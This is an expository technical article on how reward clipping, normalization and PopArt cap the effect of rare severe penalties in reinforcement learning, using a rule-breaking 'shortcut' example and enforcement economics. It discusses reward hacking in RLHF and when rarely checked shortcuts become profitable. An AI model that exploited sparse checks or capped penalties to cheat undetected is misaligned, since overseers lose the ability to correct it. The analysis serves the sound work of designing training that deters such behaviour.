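# Reward clipping and normalization as caps on penalties in reinforcement learning

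## How a penalty reaches a model's weights, and why severity might replace checking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its actions. A rule or a second model gives each result a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with high rewards become more common. A penalty is a reward below zero, which trainers use to discourage behavior such as cheating on a task, breaking a safety rule or driving a robot into a wall.

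The penalty a trainer sets goes through several stages of arithmetic before it changes the model's weights, the adjustable values that determine its behavior. At some of those stages, trainers clip numbers to a fixed range or normalize them by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both computed from recent data. They do this mainly to keep learning stable, but it may also leave a very large penalty with no more effect than a moderate one.

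The side effect matters most where checking is expensive. If a trainer can inspect only one answer in a hundred for rule-breaking, a natural response is to make the penalty a hundred times bigger. Economists have long studied this idea, mostly as applied to theft and pollution.

### Severity as a substitute for checking

Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that a less certain punishment should be a more severe one. The modern analysis starts with Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. It does without special theories of the criminal character and assumes that a person offends when the expected utility of doing so beats whatever else the person could do with the time. If the offense brings income Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is worth f in money, the expected utility is

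p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U turns income into utility. For a risk-neutral person, who responds only to averages, this comes down to Y − pf. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine then deters exactly as well as a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine.

The two are not equal for the enforcer. Becker adds up three social losses: the net damage from offenses, the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of the punishments themselves. If the enforcer cuts p and raises f in proportion, risk-neutral offenders behave as before, so the damage stays the same. The total amount of punishment also stays the same, because fewer people are punished but each is punished more severely. Spending on police and courts falls, however, so the enforcer should keep lowering p toward zero and raising f to hold pf constant.

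The essay put no formal upper bound on the fine, but later work did. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) caps the fine at the violator's wealth and proves that the best fine takes all of it. The proof assumes that people violate a rule whenever their gain exceeds the expected fine, pf. If the fine is below the cap, the enforcer can raise it and spend less on detection while holding pf constant, which saves money without changing anyone's behavior. In the same model, it is best to let some harmful violations through, because close to full deterrence the last bit of checking costs more than it saves.

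Legal systems generally do not work this way, and the literature gives several reasons why they shouldn't. People who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and moderate values of both work better for them. Becker thought actual offenders were like this because, in studies of seven American felonies, the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. Juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Polinsky and Shavell add that high sanctions can lead violators to work harder to avoid detection, and that a ruinous fine reduces social welfare when risk-averse people violate anyway and bear the risk of paying it. This loss disappears if the law fines only people who are at fault and everyone complies, because nobody is then fined, but it returns if the checks make mistakes.

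A trained program looks like a better candidate for severe penalties than a person in two ways. First, Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the learner's goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, which makes the learner risk-neutral in the sense that favors large f and small p. Second, a program has no wealth to run out of. But mistaken checks are still a problem, and a capable enough program still has an incentive to hide.

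### The shortcut example

Suppose a program can either do a task properly or take a shortcut that breaks a rule. Obeying earns 0. A shortcut earns 1 if nobody checks it and −1,000 if a check catches it, and checks catch 1% of shortcuts. The expected reward of a shortcut is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 0.99 − 10 = −9.01

so obeying is better, and by much more than necessary. Write F for the penalty size, meaning how far below zero the trainer sets the reward for a caught violation. The shortcut loses to obeying whenever F exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 99 when p = 0.01. (An offender who keeps the loot and pays the fine as well would face a threshold of 100. Here the penalty replaces the gain.)

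| Check probability p | Penalty size F must exceed | Checks per 10,000 shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 10 |

With F = 1,000, the trainer could check only one shortcut in a thousand, and taking the shortcut would still yield slightly less reward on average than not taking it. This is the economists' trade of more severe penalties for less checking. It works only if the full −1,000 reaches the weight update, which can be prevented by a step such as reward clipping, which replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range.

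### Reward, return, value and advantage

The calculation above shows which choice is better. Explaining how a program comes to make that choice requires some vocabulary.

The policy is the program's rule for choosing actions, given as probabilities. A policy might take the shortcut half the time. When the program is a language model, the model itself is the policy, and as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, trainers usually give one reward to a whole answer. In longer tasks, such as a video game, rewards arrive at many moments, and the learner has to add them up. The return is that sum, usually with later rewards discounted:

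G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with γ between 0 and 1. The value V of a situation is the return the learner expects from it under its current policy. Q is the return it expects after one particular action in that situation. The advantage is the difference, A = Q − V, or how much better the action is than the policy's own average.

The policy that uses the shortcut half the time has a value of −4.505, the average of −9.01 for the shortcut and 0 for obeying. The shortcut therefore has an advantage of −4.505, and obeying has an advantage of +4.505.

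A learner doesn't know these figures at the start. It has to estimate them from single outcomes, and each shortcut brings either 1 or −1,000, never the average of −9.01. When severe penalties are this rare, all of the deterrence comes from one outcome in a hundred, and the other ninety-nine are small rewards for breaking the rule.

### Two ways a penalty teaches

One family of algorithms learns values. Q-learning, the best known of them, keeps an estimate of Q for every action and moves it toward each new outcome. Murphy gives the update as

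Q ← Q + η × [r + γ × max Q(next) − Q]

where η is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the algorithm corrects at once, and max Q(next) is the best estimate available in the situation that follows. Nothing follows in the shortcut example, so the rule reduces to Q ← Q + η(r − Q). If η shrinks as one over the number of tries, the estimate is simply the average of all outcomes so far, and it settles at −9.01 given enough of them.

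With a fixed learning rate, even a penalty that is large enough in expectation can fade from the estimate before the next catch. Let η = 0.1 and suppose a long run of unchecked shortcuts has brought the estimate up to 1. One catch drops it to −99.1. Each unchecked shortcut then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, and after 44 of them the estimate is above zero, so the shortcut again looks better than obeying. On average, 99 unchecked shortcuts separate one catch from the next. A learner that has stopped taking shortcuts will accumulate those 44 slowly, but most learners keep trying actions at random now and then.

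Extra severity also has a limited effect here. A learner that always picks the action with the higher estimate responds only to the ranking, so lowering one action's estimate from −9 to −9,000 doesn't change the choice if the other action already ranks higher.

Policy-gradient algorithms change the policy directly. A gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that some quantity rises fastest, and Lambert reduces the whole family to one line:

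change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) points toward weights that make the action more likely, and Ψ is a score for how well the action turned out. Each update makes the action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the score's size. The score can be the raw return, but most methods use an estimate of the advantage, which subtracts a baseline from the return to make the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate value model to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses no value model and instead compares several answers to the same prompt.

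The penalty lowers the probability of one action in the policy, but the policy itself keeps no record of how large the penalty was.

### From the reward to the weights, step by step

Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. A critic learns values, and an actor, the policy, learns from advantages calculated using those values. Murphy's pseudocode gives a convenient order for the steps. Suppose the policy takes the shortcut half the time, the critic correctly estimates the value as −4.505, and a check catches a shortcut.

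1. Reward. The trainer's rule assigns r = −1,000.
2. Value target. The algorithm adds the discounted value of whatever comes next, y = r + γV(next). The episode ends here, so y = −1,000.
3. Advantage. It subtracts the value it expected, which leaves −1,000 + 4.505 = −995.495.
4. Loss. A loss is a number that training tries to lower. The critic's loss is the squared error, about 991,000. The actor's loss is −A × log π(shortcut), which falls as the shortcut becomes less likely.
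5. Gradient. The algorithm works out how the loss responds to each weight. If the policy has a single weight, the log-odds of taking the shortcut, the slope of the actor's loss is about 498.
6. Optimizer step. The optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the weights. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the log-odds by 4.98, and the probability of a shortcut falls from 50% to about 0.7%.

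An unchecked shortcut from the same starting point has an advantage of 5.505 and raises the probability from 50% to 50.7%. Averaged over many shortcuts, the rare large decreases outweigh the frequent small increases, so the log-odds fall by about 0.023 per shortcut.

In this bare version, F passes through every step at full strength. If F doubles to 2,000, the same catch takes the probability from 50% to around 0.005% once the critic has adjusted. Practical training code is rarely this bare. Lambert warns that PPO's reuse of old samples can cause destructively large updates if nothing restrains it, so trainers may clip the reward, rescale the target, normalize the advantage, limit the gradient, or pick an optimizer that largely ignores the gradient's size. Any of these can act as a cap, a step that stops a larger F from producing a larger effect.

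### Four meanings of "maximal penalty"

The economic argument leads to using the largest available penalty. For a trained program, "largest available penalty" can mean at least four things, and caps affect them differently.

The simplest limit on a penalty is the largest number that can be written in the reward. In law, the violator's wealth limits a fine, while in code the number format limits the penalty. Standard 32-bit arithmetic overflows near 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a squared-error loss overflows much earlier, at penalties of around 2 × 10¹⁹. Both limits are far above any penalty needed to discourage a shortcut worth 1.

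A trainer might instead mean the largest single update to the weights, which grows with F unless there is a cap. With a cap, penalties of 1,000 and 1,000,000 can produce the same update, and the maximum depends on the training set-up rather than on the penalties in the reward file.

The lasting change in the policy has a separate limit. A probability cannot fall below zero, so an action already at 0.7% can fall only a little further. Later training can also undo the change, as the 44 unchecked shortcuts did to the value estimate. And because a neural network uses the same weights for many behaviors, a large step away from the shortcut may well damage behaviors the trainer wanted to keep.

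"Strongest deterrent" can also mean the penalty that most deters a learner that foresees it, which is the meaning economists have in mind. Their offender knows p and f, multiplies them, and decides not to offend, so in the ideal case nobody ever pays the fine. Q-learning and policy gradients respond only to penalties that have actually arrived, so a penalty that no check ever triggers changes no weights. Only a model that could predict its own training, and acted on the prediction, would respond to F in advance, and if it predicted well, it would expect the penalty that remains after the caps.

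## Clipping rewards and errors in DQN and PPO

A cap can be applied as early as the reward itself. The best-known example comes from DQN (deep Q-network), a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates values. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013) trained it on seven Atari games from screen images and the score, using the same network, algorithm and settings for every game. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

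Some Atari games award points one at a time and others by the hundred, so DQN's training code changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros alone. Mnih and colleagues explained that this limits the size of the error derivatives, which drive the weight updates, and so makes it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. They also acknowledged the drawback that the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one. The change applied only during training, and the evaluation used the real scores.

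The 2015 version of DQN instead clips both rewards and temporal-difference errors to the range from −1 to 1, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). A temporal-difference error is the gap between a value estimate and the target the algorithm moves it toward, the term in brackets in the Q-learning update. The 2013 and 2015 reward rules both turn a penalty of −1,000 into −1. They differ only for fractional rewards between −1 and 1. For example, the 2013 rule turns 0.2 into 1, while the 2015 rule leaves it unchanged.

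### The shortcut example with a clipped reward

Clipping to [−1, 1] leaves the gain from an unchecked shortcut at 1 and shrinks the penalty from 1,000 to 1. The expected reward of a shortcut is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = +0.98

where it was −9.01 before. Obeying still earns 0, so the program learns to take the shortcut. A larger F changes nothing, because −1,000,000 also becomes −1.

Now suppose the code clips rewards to [−c, c], with c at least 1 and F at least as large as c. The expected reward is (1 − p) − pc, which is negative only if

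p > 1/(1 + c)

| Clip bound c | Check probability p must exceed | Checks per 10,000 shortcuts (more than) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1,667 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 909 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 99 |

The clip bound limits the penalty, as the violator's wealth limits the fine in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Once the fine reaches that limit, the enforcer can increase deterrence only by checking more.

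The formula assumes a gain of 1. If the trainer first divided every reward by 1,000, the gain would be 0.001 and the penalty −1, and the clip would change neither. So a clip limits how large the penalty can be relative to the other rewards, and a trainer who knows about it can make the penalty relatively larger by shrinking the other rewards. This wouldn't work under the 2013 rule, which turns 0.001 back into 1.

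Clipping does far less harm when the penalty is certain. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) gives the example of an agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and many more for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. To solve the task, it only has to learn that stepping off is worse than moving toward the goal, not how large the penalty is. Even if the penalty were clipped to −1, the agent would still lose its progress when it fell. Clipping does more harm when only one in a hundred violations is penalized, because the penalty then has to be large to make up for being rare.

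### Error clipping as a second cap

The obvious repair is to stop clipping rewards. In DQN this is not enough, because the algorithm also clips the error. For the shortcut example the update becomes

Q ← Q + η × clip(r − Q, −1, 1)

This is what gradient descent does if the Huber loss replaces the squared error. For an error e and a threshold c, the Huber loss is

H(e) = ½e² if |e| ≤ c, and c|e| − ½c² otherwise

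The slope of the Huber loss equals the error when the error is between −c and c, and stays at −c or c outside that range. With c = 1, an outcome 1,000 points away from the estimate produces a gradient of the same size as an outcome 1 point away.

The estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls balance. Suppose it lies between 0 and 1. Unchecked shortcuts make up 99% of the outcomes, and each pulls it up by 1 − Q. Catches make up the other 1%, and each pulls it down by 1, the most that the clip allows. The balance is

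0.99 × (1 − Q) = 0.01 × 1

which gives Q = 98/99, or about 0.99. Squared error would give −9.01. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, work through the mirror image of this problem, an action that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Squared error settles at the true average of 1, and the Huber loss settles at 1/99.

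F does not appear in the balance equation. When the estimate is zero or above, rewards of −1 and −1,000 both produce an error of −1 or below, which the clip turns into −1. A DQN learner that favors the shortcut therefore makes the same updates whether or not the code also clips the reward. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the earlier example, a catch takes the estimate from 1 to −99.1 without error clipping, but only to 0.9 with it. Eleven clipped catches in a row are needed to push the estimate below zero.

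Widening the error threshold helps as much as widening the reward clip. With threshold c, the balance is at Q = 1 − pc/(1 − p), which is negative when p > 1/(1 + c), the same condition as for the reward clip.

This calculation is exact only because nothing follows the shortcut. In a longer task, DQN takes the value of the next situation from a target network, an older copy of the network that it refreshes periodically, so the target keeps changing. Patterson and colleagues point out that the clipped update then minimizes no known loss function, and that it is still unknown where the update settles. They add that error clipping made learning more stable in some early experiments but did not do so consistently in wider tests.

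Patterson and colleagues propose averaging the errors in each situation before applying the Huber function. DQN applies the function to each outcome separately and then averages, so a rare outcome loses its influence. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for every situation, their version settles on the true expected return, which is −9.01 in the shortcut example. The clip matters only when situations have to share weights, where it stops one badly predicted situation from distorting the others. In one of their tests, which resembles the shortcut example, an episode has a 1% chance of ending at once with a reward of −1,000 and otherwise continues as a random walk through 49 states. Their loss gave slightly more accurate values there than squared error, but it is harder to compute because the algorithm has to learn an extra quantity to estimate the averages.

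Removing both clips can also make the learner give too much weight to rare, large rewards or penalties. DQN stores past outcomes and learns from them repeatedly, and a popular addition called prioritized replay picks outcomes with large errors more often. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof trained with squared error and measured the effect on a rare reward of 100. Prioritized replay raised that reward's share of the samples about six percentage points above its share of the stored outcomes. Before any correction for the uneven sampling, this added 6.2 to an average that should have been about 1. For the same reason, the learner would overestimate how much a rare penalty lowers the average.

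### What Atari agents did under clipping

In most Atari games the nonzero rewards lie outside the range from −1 to 1, so a clipped agent learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever they are worth. To see how much this matters, van Hasselt and colleagues replaced both the reward clip and the error clip in Double DQN, an improved DQN, with PopArt, a method that rescales value targets as they change. They compared this agent with the ordinary clipped one on 57 games.

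In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet. The agent trained with clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets and scored 2,711, while the agent trained with unclipped rewards learned to chase ghosts and scored 4,964.

In Time Pilot, by contrast, the clipped agent scored higher, with 8,339 points to the unclipped agent's 4,870. The unclipped agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result partly to short-sightedness, since both agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and so took account of only the next dozen or so seconds. Over a whole game, the clipped agent's safer and more uniform strategy earned more points.

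Without clipping, the score rose from 5,409 to 49,066 in Centipede and fell from 60,142 to 589 in Star Gunner. Across all 57 games, the clipped and unclipped agents were about even. The unclipped agent did at least as well on 32 games, and the median difference was 0.4% in its favor.

The comparison changes reward clipping, error clipping and normalization together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also involves large gains rather than large penalties. But the clip is symmetric, so an agent that can't distinguish the reward for a ghost from the reward for a pellet would also be unable to distinguish a penalty of −1,000 from one of −1.

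van Hasselt and colleagues also ran the agent with no clipping and no replacement for it. The typical size of the gradient then varied between games by a factor of more than a million, compared with nearly ten thousand for the clipped agent. No single learning rate could suit all of them, which was the problem that clipping was there to solve.

### Reward scaling and clipping in PPO

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares the standard PPO code with the original PPO paper and lists nine additions that the original barely describes or leaves out, two of which change the reward.

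Reward scaling keeps a running discounted sum of rewards, R ← γR + r, and divides each reward by the running standard deviation of that sum. It does not subtract a mean, so penalties stay negative and zeros stay zero. Reward clipping then limits the result to a fixed range, usually [−5, 5] or [−10, 10].

The order matters a good deal for the shortcut example. If the code only clipped to [−10, 10], the shortcut would earn 0.99 − 0.1 = +0.89 on average, and the program would learn it. With scaling first, the penalty inflates the standard deviation, and this shrinks the gain. Take the policy that uses the shortcut half the time, and treat each answer as its own episode. Half the rewards are 0, 49.5% are 1 and 0.5% are −1,000, so the standard deviation is about 70.6. After scaling, the gain is 0.014 and the penalty is −14.2, which the clip raises to −10. The expected reward of a shortcut is

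0.99 × 0.014 + 0.01 × (−10) ≈ −0.086

and the penalty still deters. It is about 700 times as large as the gain, well above the 99 that p = 0.01 requires.

Increasing F to 1,000,000 leaves the scaled penalty at −14.2, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to F. The clipped penalty stays at −10, and the gain shrinks to 0.000014. The program then receives almost no signal about anything except the penalty.

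The deterrence can also wear off. Suppose the code computes the standard deviation from recent data, and the policy improves until it takes the shortcut in only 0.5% of episodes. A catch now happens once in 20,000 episodes, and the standard deviation falls to about 7.1. The gain rises to 0.14, while the clip keeps the penalty at −10. The shortcut then earns 0.14 − 0.10, or about +0.04, on average. It becomes worth taking again once the shortcut rate falls below a threshold of about 1% for a clip at 10, or about 4% for a clip at 5. Code that computes the standard deviation over the whole run would reach the threshold much later. A larger F lowers the threshold, so a more severe penalty still helps in this set-up.

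Engstrom and colleagues tested how much these coding details affect performance, using simulated walking robots. In their most detailed experiment, they tested all 16 on/off combinations of four of the nine: reward scaling, clipping of the value model's updates, a special initialization of the weights, and a learning rate that shrinks during training. For each combination, they tried a range of learning rates with five random seeds and kept the best. Reward scaling, the initialization and the shrinking learning rate each made a significant difference, and the highest scores required all three.

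They also compared PPO with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), with and without the coding details. They averaged each result over at least 80 trained agents.

| Task | PPO, with details | PPO, without | TRPO, with details | TRPO, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 1,030 | 586 |

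On all three tasks, adding the details could change the score more than switching algorithms. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) likewise credit most of PPO's advantage to such techniques, including reward normalization. They most emphasize generalized advantage estimation, which blends advantage estimates over different numbers of steps.

This is good evidence for reward scaling but very little for reward clipping. Engstrom and colleagues lacked the computing power to include clipping in the 16 combinations, and the table above doesn't separate its effect from that of everything else. When they searched for the best settings for a variant of PPO, they found reward bounds of 2.5 for Hopper, 10 for Humanoid and 30 for Walker2d. The usual 5 or 10 therefore looks more like a convention than a value that training depends on.

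### Bounded rewards for language models

Many recent language-model pipelines don't need to clip rewards because their rewards cannot be large. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with no reward model. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses the same two values and drops a length penalty that its baseline method normally includes. *ConfClip* (2025) starts from −1 for a wrong answer, then weights the reward by the model's confidence and clips it.

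If the reward is always 0 or 1, a check can only withhold the reward. A model that can't solve a problem honestly gets 0 whether it is caught cheating or doesn't cheat, so cheating raises its expected reward unless the probability of a check is 100%.

Reward models score answers on open-ended tasks, and their scores have no natural limit. Theoretical work sometimes assumes one. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), for example, defines the score to lie between −1 and 1. In practice, whoever trains the model decides whether to set a limit. The *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, shows a reward-model server running with an option that normalizes the scores.

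Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that trainers should bound reward model scores for two reasons. Very high scores often come from reward hacking, where the model being trained exploits flaws in the reward model without giving better answers. Large rewards also make returns vary widely, which makes it harder to train the critic to predict values. The critic's errors then carry over into the advantages and cause overly large policy updates. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference answer from the score of the model's answer, then applies a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

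They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO under several transformations of the score. Another model then compared its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning, so a 50% win rate means no change. The table lists the win rates, adjusted for answer length, and what each transformation would do to the shortcut example. The example takes its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum from the half-and-half policy and uses a reference score of 0.

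| Transformation | Obeying | Unchecked shortcut | Caught shortcut | Average for a shortcut | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −1,000 | −9.01 | 0.1% |
| Clip to mean ± 1 standard deviation | 0 | 1 | −75.1 | +0.24 | 0.0% |
| Rescale by minimum and maximum | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 0.990 | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | −0.69 | −0.31 | −1,000 | −10.3 | 47.6% |
| PAR (sigmoid) | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.72 | 70.8% |

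PAR gave the best answers, but it would cancel the rare penalty. Under PAR, a caught shortcut can't score below 0, so shortcuts score higher on average than obeying, and the trainer would have to check about 32% of them to reverse that. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum did nearly as well and keeps the average reward for obeying higher, because stretching or shifting all rewards equally never changes which action has the higher average. But the gap is only 0.009, and noise could easily hide it from a learner.

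Plain clipping failed on both criteria. Fu and colleagues centered the clipping range on a running mean, so the range may have moved up as the model learned to produce higher scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 reduced reward hacking in another of their tests.

A ceiling of that kind has no effect on penalties. The logarithm of the sigmoid barely affects them either, since it flattens high scores but leaves very low ones almost unchanged. If reward hacking were the only concern, trainers could bound rewards from above and leave penalties alone. The critic is harder to protect, because a reward of −1,000 disturbs its estimates as much as a reward of +1,000. Fu and colleagues found that PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic.

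## PopArt: rescaling value targets as they change

Trainers clip rewards and errors because one learning rate can't suit rewards of very different sizes. PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") addresses this problem by tracking the size of recent value targets and training the network on targets rescaled by that size. Van Hasselt and colleagues used it in place of both clips in their Atari comparison.

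Unlike clipping, rescaling keeps a penalty of −1,000 distinct from one of −1. It still limits how large the rescaled penalty can be in a single update, and that limit doesn't depend on the penalty's original size.

### The algorithm

The last layer of the network computes a normalized value, n = w · h + b, where h is the output of the layers below, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. PopArt turns this into the actual value estimate using a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ:

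V = σ × n + μ

Each time a target Y arrives, the algorithm takes three steps.

1. It updates the statistics. The tracking rate β is the weight that the newest target gets in the running averages, and ν is the running average of the squared targets.

   μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY
   ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²
   σ ← √(ν − μ²)

2. It rewrites the last layer so that V stays the same for every input.

   w ← (σ_old / σ_new) × w
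   b ← (σ_old × b + μ_old − μ_new) / σ_new

3. It trains the network by gradient descent on the squared difference between n and the normalized target, (Y − μ)/σ.

The shortcut example shows why step 2 is needed. Suppose the learner takes the shortcut half the time and no check has caught it for a long while. Half the recent targets are 0 and half are 1, so μ and σ are both 0.5. The network has learned normalized values of −1 for obeying and +1 for the shortcut, which convert to 0 and 1. Then a check catches the learner, and the target is −1,000. With β = 0.0001, μ falls to 0.4 and σ jumps to 10. If the last layer stayed the same, the old outputs would now convert to −9.6 and +10.4, so the penalty would have raised the shortcut's estimated value from 1 to 10.4. Step 2 adjusts the last layer so that the outputs become about −0.04 and +0.06, which still convert to 0 and 1. Step 3 then lowers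 the shortcut's value from 1.

### The limit on a normalized target

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 2, that the normalized target always satisfies

|Y − μ| / σ ≤ √((1 − β)/β)

The limit depends only on β. For β = 0.0001 it is 100, whatever the penalty and whatever targets came before.

It holds because the new target enters the statistics before the algorithm normalizes it. Let D be the distance from Y to the old mean, and s the old standard deviation. The mean moves a fraction β of the way toward Y, and the variance becomes (1 − β)(s² + βD²). The square of the normalized target is therefore

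(1 − β)D² / (s² + βD²)

When D is very large, s² becomes negligible and D² cancels, leaving (1 − β)/β. Beyond a certain size, increasing the penalty raises the standard deviation in the same proportion as the penalty's distance from the mean.

The table applies this to the catch described above, for several penalty sizes. The last column gives the size of the update to the layers below the final layer, as a multiple of the update that an error of one standard deviation would have caused before the catch.

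| Penalty size F | σ after the catch | Normalized target, old statistics | Normalized target, PopArt | Update to the lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −3 | −3.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.51 | −21 | −20.6 | 21.1 |
| 100 | 1.12 | −201 | −89.5 | 40.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | −2,001 | −99.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | −2,000,001 | −100.0 | 0.005 |

The update to the lower layers is largest for a penalty of about 50 and shrinks for larger penalties. The gradient that reaches those layers is the normalized error (the gap between the normalized target and the network's output) multiplied by the last layer's weights. Step 2 has already reduced those weights to match the larger σ. With plain gradient descent, a penalty of 1,000,000 therefore moves the lower layers one-thousandth as much as a penalty of 1,000.

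Updating the statistics in batches raises the limit. If the code averages 32 targets before each update, each target has a weight of only β/32, and the limit rises from 100 to about 566.

### Why the estimate can still reach −9.01

The limit applies to normalized units, and converting back to real units multiplies by σ, which has grown with the penalty. Take the simplest possible network, which has only a separate constant b for each action. Gradient descent moves b by η times the normalized error, and V moves by σ times as much. The two factors of σ cancel:

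V ← V + η(Y − V)

This is the ordinary update. With η = 0.1, a catch takes the estimate from 1 to −99.1, exactly as it would without PopArt.

For deeper networks, van Hasselt and colleagues prove more generally that PopArt with gradient descent produces the same outputs as an ordinary network whose last layer learns from the raw errors and whose lower layers have their updates divided by σ². The last layer can therefore adapt to targets of any size without large targets inflating the lower layers' updates. Without the division by σ², doubling the targets eventually quadruples those updates, because both the errors and the last-layer weights that multiply them double.

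Squared error still pulls each estimate toward the average outcome. For the policy that takes the shortcut half the time, accurate statistics are μ = −4.505 and σ = 70.6. The normalized values are −0.064 for the shortcut and +0.064 for obeying, which convert back to −9.01 and 0 on the original scale. Error clipping gave 0.99 for the shortcut because it shrank the rare large errors and left the common small ones unchanged. PopArt divides both by nearly the same σ, so the penalty keeps its weight relative to the gain.

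A larger F doesn't make the difference between the two values much easier to learn, though. After normalization, they are 0.128 apart when F is 1,000, and the gap can't exceed about 0.142 however large F becomes. Individual normalized outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, so the learner still needs many of them to detect the difference.

### When catches are rarer than the tracking rate

The running averages mostly reflect the last 1/β targets, or 10,000 of them when β = 0.0001. If every answer takes the shortcut and p = 0.01, those targets include about 100 catches, and one more hardly changes σ. The normalized target for a catch is then −√((1 − p)/p), or −9.95, for any F. This is the formula in Proposition 2 with p in place of β, so the limit of 100 only matters when p is near or below β.

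Suppose instead that p is one in a million and F is 2,000,000, which makes the average reward of a shortcut −1. A learner that takes the shortcut half the time goes 2,000,000 targets between catches on average. After a catch, σ takes about 212,000 targets to fall most of the way back. For nearly all of the remaining time, the statistics are close to what they would be if there were no penalty. The next catch then has a normalized target of −100, whereas statistics computed over the whole history would have made it −1,414.

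The lower layers are affected most because their updates are divided by σ². An unchecked shortcut in the quiet period gets a weight of 4, while the catch gets a weight of about 1/400,000,000, so those layers learn almost entirely from unpunished shortcuts. The last layer still receives the full penalty, but with a fixed learning rate, later unchecked shortcuts gradually undo its effect. With η = 0.0001 and the simple one-constant network, a catch takes the estimate from 1 to −199. The estimate is back above zero after about 53,000 unchecked shortcuts, while the next catch comes, on average, a million shortcuts later.

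A recent method for training language models has a milder version of this problem. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) divide the critic's loss on each prompt by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers to that prompt. Dividing by the true standard deviation would even out the gradients and leave the average reward as the best prediction. In practice they estimate it from the same answers that train the critic, which they acknowledge can introduce bias. For example, if all answers use the shortcut and p = 0.01, about 72% of groups of 32 answers contain no catch. Under the rule they propose for discrete rewards, such a group gets about twice the weight of a group with one catch, so the critic would settle near −4.4 instead of −9.01. The method did make training more stable in their tests on coding, mathematics and search, with one run per method and task.

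Van Hasselt and colleagues tested PopArt on a regression problem with rare large targets. A small network received a whole number from 0 to 1,023 in binary and had to output the same number. Every 1,000 samples, it received 65,535 instead. They compared plain gradient descent, normalization without step 2, and full PopArt, tuning each one separately and running it 50 times.

Plain gradient descent needed a learning rate one-tenth that of the other methods to avoid harmful updates, and its error barely fell between the large targets. Normalization without step 2 learned faster, but its error was high after each large target because the new statistics had changed the predictions for all the small numbers. PopArt did much better than either, and worked best with a tracking rate of about 0.32, which limits every normalized target to 1.5.

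In that test, the target 65,535 always came with its own distinctive input, so the network could treat it as a separate case. When checks are rare and unannounced, the learner can't tell in advance which shortcuts will be caught, so the penalty has to lower the estimate for all of them. The experiment is good evidence that PopArt protects ordinary predictions from a rare large target, but it provides little evidence about how well a rare penalty deters shortcuts.

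The Atari game Asterix has a rare, severe penalty. Its six-digit score counter returns to zero at 1,000,000, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000 in a single step. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, point out that the ideal policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. When they trained an agent on Asterix with PopArt, its performance collapsed repeatedly. They attribute this to the short period over which PopArt tracks its statistics.

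Their settings may have contributed. They used a tracking rate of 0.001, for which Proposition 2 limits normalized targets to a magnitude of about 32, but they also capped σ at 1,000. With σ at that cap, a target of −1,000,000 still normalizes to about −1,000.

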